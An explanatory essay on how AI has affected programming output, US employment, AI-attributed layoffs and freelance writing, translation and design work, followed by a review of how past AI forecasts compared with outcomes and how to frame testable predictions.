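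Two studies from 2026 looked at what programmers produce with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the worry that AI only adds careless code. But the order gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes, and poor code can stay in a product for years without anyone reversing it.

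Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. People can use only so many new programs, so downloads might have lagged even if all the new software was good.

The difference between 180% and 30% is about what one would expect if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time for a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 77% as long as before, and a team can release 30% more. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56% unless the other steps also became faster.

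## What has happened to human jobs so far

Productivity figures can't show whether the room for human work is shrinking, because a team that can release 30% more software might employ fewer programmers or simply produce more software. Figures on hiring, layoffs and pay are more direct evidence. So far they point to losses in a few kinds of work, most clearly freelance writing and translation, and to little effect on American employment overall.

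### The American job market in late 2026

The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell, to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that it fell because the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about 178,000. If 41 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate drops from 4.1% to 4.0% although nobody has found work. The labour force had shrunk by a million people over the year. Some of them may have given up on jobs that AI now does, but others will have retired, and the unemployment rate doesn't show how many are in each group.

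Economists have offered explanations for the stalled hiring that don't involve AI. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks employers have almost run out of people to hire. But firms short of workers usually raise pay, and hourly wages had grown by only 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points instead to high interest rates and inflation. Of the industries Rainey lists, leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs, 31,000, and language models can do little of its work.

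One month's job figure is also weak evidence of AI's effect. The monthly change in U.S. jobs in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). Swings this large would hide an effect of a few thousand jobs a month.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about one layoff for every 700 of the 148 million American jobs covered by OpenAI's study of job risks, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

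The count includes only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out many other ways AI could reduce human work, such as when a firm freezes hiring or doesn't replace a copywriter who leaves, or when a client stops using a freelance translator.

The count of layoffs attributed to AI may also include some that AI didn't cause, because a manager might rather talk about new technology than about falling sales. Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI can't do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work.

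The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely in Challenger's monthly figures. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. The timing of a few large announcements, or a change in the reasons companies like to give, could explain the drop more easily than a decline in AI's ability to replace people.

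Workers themselves report far more job losses to AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI. Applied to 148 million jobs, that would be over four million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. Only about 40 people in the poll would have reported such a loss, so the estimate is rough, and workers may be no better than employers at identifying the cause. The poll also left out people who were still unemployed, which would make the share too low. Of those polled, 6% had moved into roles created by AI and 9% had received promotions linked to it.

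Goldman has also modelled AI's net effect on employment in the affected industries. Its June estimate was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average monthly number of layoffs in its count. The bank finds that employment has grown more slowly, and unemployment is higher, in the parts of the economy that use AI most. This relationship is statistically significant, but causation could partly run the other way, because struggling businesses have a strong reason to try AI to save money.

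Meanwhile, building data centres has created work. Goldman estimates that since 2022, construction employment tied to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the general trend in construction would suggest. Subtracting layoffs from this number would not give the net change in jobs, because an electrician who leaves a housing project for a data centre could raise it without any new job appearing. The work also ends when the building is finished, and few graphic designers who lose clients can become electricians.

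### Freelance writing, translation and design

Freelance marketplaces can reveal effects that national statistics miss. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that AI's early effects may not appear in ordinary employment figures, because AI often automates a few of a worker's tasks without replacing the worker. On Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short projects, a client who gives one task to AI posts one fewer job.

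The table compares two sets of early figures. For the first, Xinrong Zhu and colleagues measured how demand for freelance work changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, relative to demand for less exposed freelance work such as audio and video services. The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs* reports their results. The second set, from the business magazine Entrepreneur, shows how the number of Upwork postings changed between November 2022 and February 2024, with no comparison group.

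| Freelance work | Demand relative to less exposed work | Number of postings |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | −30% | −33% |
| Coding | −20% | up, for web development |
| Images and graphic design | −17% | up |
| Translation | not given | −19% |
| Customer service | not given | −16% |

The two columns can both be right, even though graphic design seems to have grown in one and shrunk in the other. If work less exposed to AI grew by 30% and design by 8%, demand for design would be 17% lower than if it had kept pace. Designers would then have more work than before, but less than they could have expected without AI.

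For writing, both methods give a fall of about a third. A general slump in freelancing probably doesn't explain this, since postings rose in almost every other category. The coding result is less certain because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. Zhu found that pay rates barely changed, and suggests that AI was mainly replacing short, simple jobs.

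The most recent large study covers January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes how Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts. They compared job categories more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, before and after ChatGPT. Demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7%. That figure combines all the exposed categories, so demand for writing could have fallen much more.

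Siddiq and Zhang also found that in exposed categories, a freelancer's education, work history, ratings and profile became about 7.8% less useful for predicting demand, while the hourly rate became more useful. They attribute this to AI making skilled and unskilled freelancers more interchangeable, so that clients choose the cheaper one. AI may instead have made applications harder to judge. The Hustle mentions a client who received 300 applications for two jobs and believed that ChatGPT had written more than 200 of them. Clients who can't trust a polished profile might also choose by price, even if expertise matters as much as ever. This second explanation fits profiles better than ratings, which come from previous clients.

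Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that demand for freelancers in writing and translation fell most for the experienced, while in coding it fell for beginners as companies looked for people with more experience. AI seems to have taken over the harder parts of translators' work but the easier parts of programmers' work, a pattern that resembles Autor and Thompson's contrast between inventory clerks and accounting clerks.

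The same researchers found that total demand for freelancers had risen since ChatGPT's release, and that demand for work on chatbots and language software had almost tripled. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* reports a similar division. Some research found that earnings fell by up to 14% for highly exposed freelancers, while Upwork says that contracts worth over $1,000 have become more common. This growth doesn't help a copywriter who has lost a third of their clients unless they can do the new work.

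### Young programmers, illustrators and customer service staff

Most people work for an employer rather than on a marketplace, and the evidence about their jobs is thinner. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an August 2026 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI to be about 19% below the expected level. Goldman Sachs also finds that unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers in general.

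The 19% gap could consist entirely of young people who were never hired, rather than people who lost their jobs. For example, firms that would normally employ 100,000 of these young people might now employ 81,000 without having laid anyone off. The size of the gap also depends on how well researchers can estimate what would have happened without AI. Hiring of beginners might have fallen anyway, because software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and a company that stops growing usually cuts its intake of beginners first.

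Older workers are affected too. Workers aged 35 and over suffer most from AI layoffs, taking about five weeks longer to find a new job, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. This is compatible with harm to young people, because only someone who already has a job can be laid off, whereas a hiring freeze mainly hurts people looking for their first job.

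The evidence on illustrators includes interviews but few measurements. For *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, the sociologists Petre and Ticona spent a year talking to artists, writers and others in creative work. The illustrator Karla Ortiz told them that she had supported herself early in her career by colouring comics and making art for video games, and that many young artists can't find such jobs now because employers use AI. The evidence on storyboard artists is weaker still and consists mostly of anecdotes, such as one about an advertising agency that stopped contracting them because AI pictures were good enough for planning.

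Interviews can't show how many jobs have been lost, but they suggest two effects that job counts would miss. Many artists learn by doing simple commissions, so losing that work could reduce the number of highly skilled artists twenty years later, even if AI never competes with the best. Petre and Ticona also think companies may adopt AI because their rivals have, before anyone knows whether it works well. In that case, a niche could shrink even though AI is a poor substitute, and could partly recover if companies change their minds.

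Customer service is among the fields where Goldman sees weaker employment, along with marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. The 16% fall in Upwork postings is consistent with this. Neither finding separates the effect of chatbots from the effects of moving call centres abroad or cutting costs for other reasons.

### How much freelance work AI can finish

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an AI agent can complete a paid freelance project by itself. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, built it from 240 projects that freelancers had done on Upwork. The projects include redesigning an engagement ring in 3D, animating an advertisement for a tree-care company, and producing a floor plan with pictures of a new bathroom. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours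 and cost $200.

The agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three people compare their work, and the project counts as automated if most of them think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, against about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

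Better models account for only part of this rise. For the July results, the researchers raised each agent's spending limit per project from $30 to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. They also ran the models in stronger agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and added a second AI that criticised each agent's work so that the agent could revise it.

Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of projects acceptably, but that doesn't mean AI is cheaper for 41.3% of them, because failed attempts also cost money. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950 at Fable 5's success rate and $363 at Fable 5.2's. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and the average project in the index is worth $633, so AI could already save money on the larger ones. But the client also has to check which results are acceptable. GPT-5.5 used an image generator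 to produce an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An AI judge was not much help, since it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while people accepted only 6.25%.

On the RLI, the models were no less likely to succeed at projects that took professionals longer, whereas METR's time horizons assume that tasks become harder for a model as they take people longer. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which can be quick for a musician, but they took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours.

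Scale Labs left out work that requires contact with the client, such as customer service and tutoring, as well as physical work and projects whose success takes a long time to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the included projects are clearly defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work supports this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

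Demand for freelance writers had fallen by about 30% long before any agent could complete 3% of the projects on the RLI. Clients evidently don't need AI to do a whole project to a professional standard. They can have it write a first draft and finish the text themselves, or accept worse writing for almost no money. But the UCLA data end in March 2026, and the best RLI score published before the July results was only 4.17%. Nobody has yet measured how the much better agents of late 2026 have affected demand.

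### What people predicted

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. In August 2026 Goldman still described the effects on jobs as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, says that by late October the bank saw them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. In freelance writing, at least, AI has done more than assist people. Text has become cheaper, but demand has not grown enough to give writers more work than before.

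Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* calls the replacement of freelancers "real, but limited and transitional". Upwork has a commercial interest in this view, since it earns money when clients hire people. The figures so far support the claim that the replacement is real and, for freelancing as a whole, limited. The losses would be transitional if demand for writers and translators recovered, or if those people found equally good work elsewhere. Studies that count contracts on one website can't show whether people who leave it find such work.

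In many jobs that survive, the work is changing. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, some of which become a regular part of their work. A marketing manager might start writing small programs while keeping the same title. That expands the manager's job, but it could also remove a small commission for a freelance programmer. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that clients ask for new combinations of skills and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. This doesn't show that AI made those projects bigger, because clients may be more willing to pay for AI specialists on large projects.

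Goldman forecasts far more job losses than it has counted so far. Its economist Joseph Briggs thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That would be about 13 million of 148 million jobs. Briggs finds that companies have usually waited for economic downturns to lay off workers because of automation, so the small number of layoffs in 2026 may be a poor guide to what follows. A recession would test this, but many people lose their jobs in any recession. To identify AI's share, researchers would need to compare occupations exposed to AI with others that downturns normally affect about as much.

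AI could also spread further without improving. Only 25% of American workplaces used it in late 2026, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Six months earlier, firms had underestimated late-2026 use by 2.3 percentage points.

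## How past forecasts of AI turned out

Goldman estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers. Many earlier forecasts about AI were off by decades. The most famous ones predicted much faster progress than occurred, but recent forecasts have more often underestimated the pace, at least for what AI can do.

### Thinking machines, radiologists and self-driving cars

In 1958 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, and the theorem prediction took 38 if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that a program settled in 1996. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted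 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was "three to eight years" away. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

Both men had seen programs solve puzzles and prove theorems in logic, which people find hard. They expected programs to soon do things people find easy, such as seeing and talking, but these turned out to be much harder for computers.

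Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, made a similar mistake about a single profession. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, because AI would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions. There is still a shortage, and researchers expect it to persist even though they project that the supply of radiologists will grow by another 26% by 2055.

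Hinton made one claim about AI's ability and another about jobs, and the headcount refutes only the claim about jobs. Even if a program could read scans better than a doctor, hospitals could still need radiologists to carry out procedures, advise colleagues and take responsibility for the diagnosis. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

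Forecasters were wrong about how soon cars would be able to drive themselves. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities, but people still drive the great majority of vehicles.

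Demonstrations made self-driving look nearly solved because they are short. A car that needs human help once every 1,000 miles will get through almost any demonstration without it. The same car, working as a taxi and covering 50,000 miles a year, would need help about once a week.

### Benchmarks that fell early

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. At the time, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition maths problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they expected 57% and the best score was about 68%.

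The MATH result was partly luck, because Google published its 50.3% score on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they were about three years too slow. Hypermind's software also stopped them from entering very wide ranges. To see whether this explained the miss, Steinhardt looked at a separate forecast for 2026 that he had commissioned from a group with a strong record and no such restriction. A score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that group's range, so the group expected a lower score even in 2026.

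The forecasters underestimated how fast models would gain abilities. They were too optimistic on only one of the four benchmarks, which measures a flaw by testing whether a model can still recognise pictures that someone has altered to fool it.

A year later Steinhardt made his own forecasts, and they were good. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reports that the 2023 score on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the score on MMLU at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. AI experts did better than the professional forecasters when they had to write down probabilities. Steinhardt had earlier thought the experts were even worse than the professionals, but he had based that on remarks in hallways.

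The same difference appeared in a larger tournament held in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average chances they gave to four things that AI went on to do:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
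|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' errors on these four results were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, because anyone who misjudged the general speed of AI would get all four wrong. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, but these would be the true joint probabilities only if the results were independent.

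Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Over all 38 questions that had been settled, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

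### A famous problem, 28 years early

The largest recent miss was in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 2,778 AI researchers expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 27 years. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and the median answer, as Todd notes, was about 2054, if anything later than the first forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

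A median of 2054 means that researchers thought the problem as likely to be solved after 2054 as before. It doesn't show that they ruled out 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to collect regular forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this one case can't show that the 2027 forecast was wrong. But that forecast looks worse alongside the tournament results, where the surprises were all in the same direction.

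Todd, who had publicly argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the wave of AI proofs. He made the forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Researchers' answers in the AI Impacts surveys also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 they estimated that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap, which is puzzling because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. On the question about tasks, researchers who had to name a year chose one 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for fixed years gave answers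 that implied 34 years. Any single date from such a survey is therefore a weak guide.

In his forecasts for LEAP, Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he estimated that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. The best score passed 32% a year early and reached 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had expected for 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but a model scored 53% by the end of 2025. He says he made the mistake, described earlier, of reading low scores in percentage points, and was not sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last. He therefore often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

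Cotra, who has studied AI forecasting for years, made the same compromise in January 2026. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

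No measurement has yet shown which of her two forecasts was better. The published figure for September's best models, more than 16 hours, fits both. Even a more precise figure could change. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would reduce 24 hours to about 19.

An early result can make a forecast look worse than it is. In spring 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the length of the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, from a starting point of 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. The forecast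 then looked too low, because a model had nearly reached the expected year-end level more than seven months early. But Todd's figure for the best models of September is still about three hours, so the forecast may turn out to be nearly right.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who already expected AI to advance quickly have been better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of them joined through social media and an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

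| Measure | When they were asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (finding security holes) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
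| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low, so they show no consistent bias. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, the upper end of what many forecasters expected, gives only $19 billion.

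*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known aggressive forecast. In its scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company, then much of the company's research, and far surpasses people during 2027. Two of its authors compared the pace of the first nine months with the pace they had predicted. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's value rising from $300 billion at publication to $500 billion in June 2025. It reached $500 billion in October, after about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's annual revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

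In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take a little over three years at 65%, and two years and eight months at 75%.

The percentage depends on the grading method. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging the same February data over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On coding time horizons, progress was slightly ahead of the curve that the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, should have produced. It was only 66% as fast as the curve the group published, which contained an error. In August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. That regrade left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a clear miss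 on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario's forecast was 85% and the best model scored 74.5%. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from the change in what was counted.

Still, 65% to 90% is close for such an extreme forecast, and closer than most cautious forecasts came. But that result covers only the easier part of the scenario, which mainly extended existing trends until late 2026. Its boldest claim, that progress will speed up sharply once AI does the research, has not yet been tested. The model behind the scenario gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to right.

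### Were company leaders only slightly too optimistic?

Todd says AI company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate AI progress in the past 18 months, and only by a little. He thinks anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger lists three forecasts by company leaders that failed in 2025, and they give his claim mixed support.

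Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. Agents did little of this in 2025, but by October 2026 they were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. At least within OpenAI, Altman's forecast came true later than he had suggested, by roughly the margin Todd allows.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The extra time Todd allowed for this forecast ended in September 2026. Whether it had come true by then depends on whose code you count, because AI companies use agents far more than other firms do.

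Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was the least accurate. Nearly a year after that deadline, models can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its staff's work met its standard for an employee. Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars, which fall outside the period Todd looks at, were wrong by years, so even leaders who work closely with a technology can make large errors in forecasting it.

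Todd's rule is also unclear for longer forecasts, because stretching six months to 18 could mean adding up to a year or multiplying by up to three. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Adding a year moves the latest date to early 2028, while tripling the wait moves it to 2031. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of Anthropic's prediction coming true on time at around 6%.

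### Slow on abilities, fast on effects?

Recent forecasters seem to have expected too little of AI technology and too much of its effect on society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar pattern in the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast up to 2026. He correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but neither came about as he described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but Chinese companies still compete with one another. The largest numerical error in *AI 2027* was in its forecast of public worry about AI.

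Revenue does not fit the pattern, because it grew faster than forecasters expected. The 421 forecasters predicted about half the revenue that AI companies earned in 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted too little. It had the largest company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Use at work also grew faster than expected. Most LEAP forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

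Forecasters have also sometimes expected AI's abilities to improve faster than they did. In her December 2024 predictions for 2025, Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, and notes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this is the reverse of the usual story. The crowd that gave image models a 90% chance of winning Scott Alexander's bet in 2023 also expected progress too soon. By contrast, AI progress overtook the sigmoid forecast of February 2026 within weeks.

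Forecasting panels have predicted AI's effect on jobs better than pundits have. Todd and most other LEAP forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Amodei warned in May 2025 that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push American unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but his forecast runs to 2030 and could still prove right.

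The errors divide more clearly by who has to act. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics and bring in revenue, which depend on AI companies and willing customers. They have overestimated how fast public opinion, politics and whole professions would change, where many other people have to change their behaviour. But this pattern is fitted to perhaps two dozen forecasts, many of which share the same few years and the same surprise.

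### Which forecasts get remembered

Only one of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger came true, and the other four predicted progress that was too fast. By its own account, the site collects the loudest predictions. This favors forecasts of fast progress, because a prediction that AI will transform the world next year is more likely to make headlines than a researcher's survey answer of 2054. The forecast that came true was also a fast one. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. Another site, the AI Prophecy Index, follows different people, including Cotra and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, so its totals may differ.

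Timing distorts the record even when nobody picks the forecasts unfairly. Suppose that in 2020 three people had predicted that AI would first solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2024, 2035 and 2054, respectively. At the end of 2025, only the first forecast would have been settled, and it would have been too early. Anyone who studied the record then would have concluded that people expect too much of AI. Nine months later, AI solved such a problem, and the other two forecasts turned out to be too late.

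AGI is still in the first of these stages. Because it has not arrived, every forecast whose date has passed, including Simon's and Minsky's, was too early. That would be true even if most people's forecasts were far too late. Benchmarks that models have already mastered have the opposite problem. They can show that many forecasts were too late, but people pay less attention to benchmarks on which progress has stalled.

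Another difficulty is that some forecasters grade their own predictions, as Todd and *AI 2027* did, although both published their misses along with their successes. Forecasting contests are more trustworthy, because the organisers fix the questions and dates before anyone knows the answers. They have produced few results so far, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, only 38 had been scored by 2025. The people who did well on those short-term questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risks. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

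## How to weigh a new prediction

Suppose a retail consultant predicts that AI will soon count the goods on shop shelves from photographs, and that stocktakers will lose their jobs. This typical prediction assumes that a present flaw, miscounting objects in pictures, will go away, and that a niche for human work will then shrink. We can estimate its probability with a few short calculations.

### State the claim so that it can fail

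The prediction can hardly fail, because "soon" sets no deadline and a single good demonstration might count as success. A testable version needs a task, a success rate, a cost and a date. One example is that by December 31, 2028, a model that any shop can buy will correctly count the items in at least 98% of 500 new shelf photographs, on its first attempt, for less than 10 cents a photograph.

How much a score means depends on the number of attempts allowed and the number of photographs tested. A model that is right one time in five would produce at least one correct count in ten attempts 89% of the time, but a shop could only find out which count was correct by sending someone to look. A model whose true accuracy is 90% has a 7% chance of getting 25 out of 25 photographs right, but practically no chance of scoring 98% on 500.

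Scott Alexander's bet on image models had precise terms, but he still had to withdraw an early claim of victory when raters judged the pictures differently, and people argued over what his eventual win proved. Before betting, both sides should therefore grade some borderline examples together and write down what they will conclude from each result.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine. If a scenario has ten independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all ten come true is only 35%. Counting how many details came true is therefore fairer than asking whether the whole scenario did.

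A success rate depends partly on how generously predictions are scored. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rates 27 of the AI 2027 scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 14 of these are confirmed, and a prediction that is on track can still fail.

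A checkable question also tends to set AI an easier task than the one people care about. For example, a model could pass a test with photographs and still fail in a dim stockroom where boxes hide other boxes. Sarma and colleagues think this gap is one reason prediction markets give earlier dates for AGI than expert surveys do.

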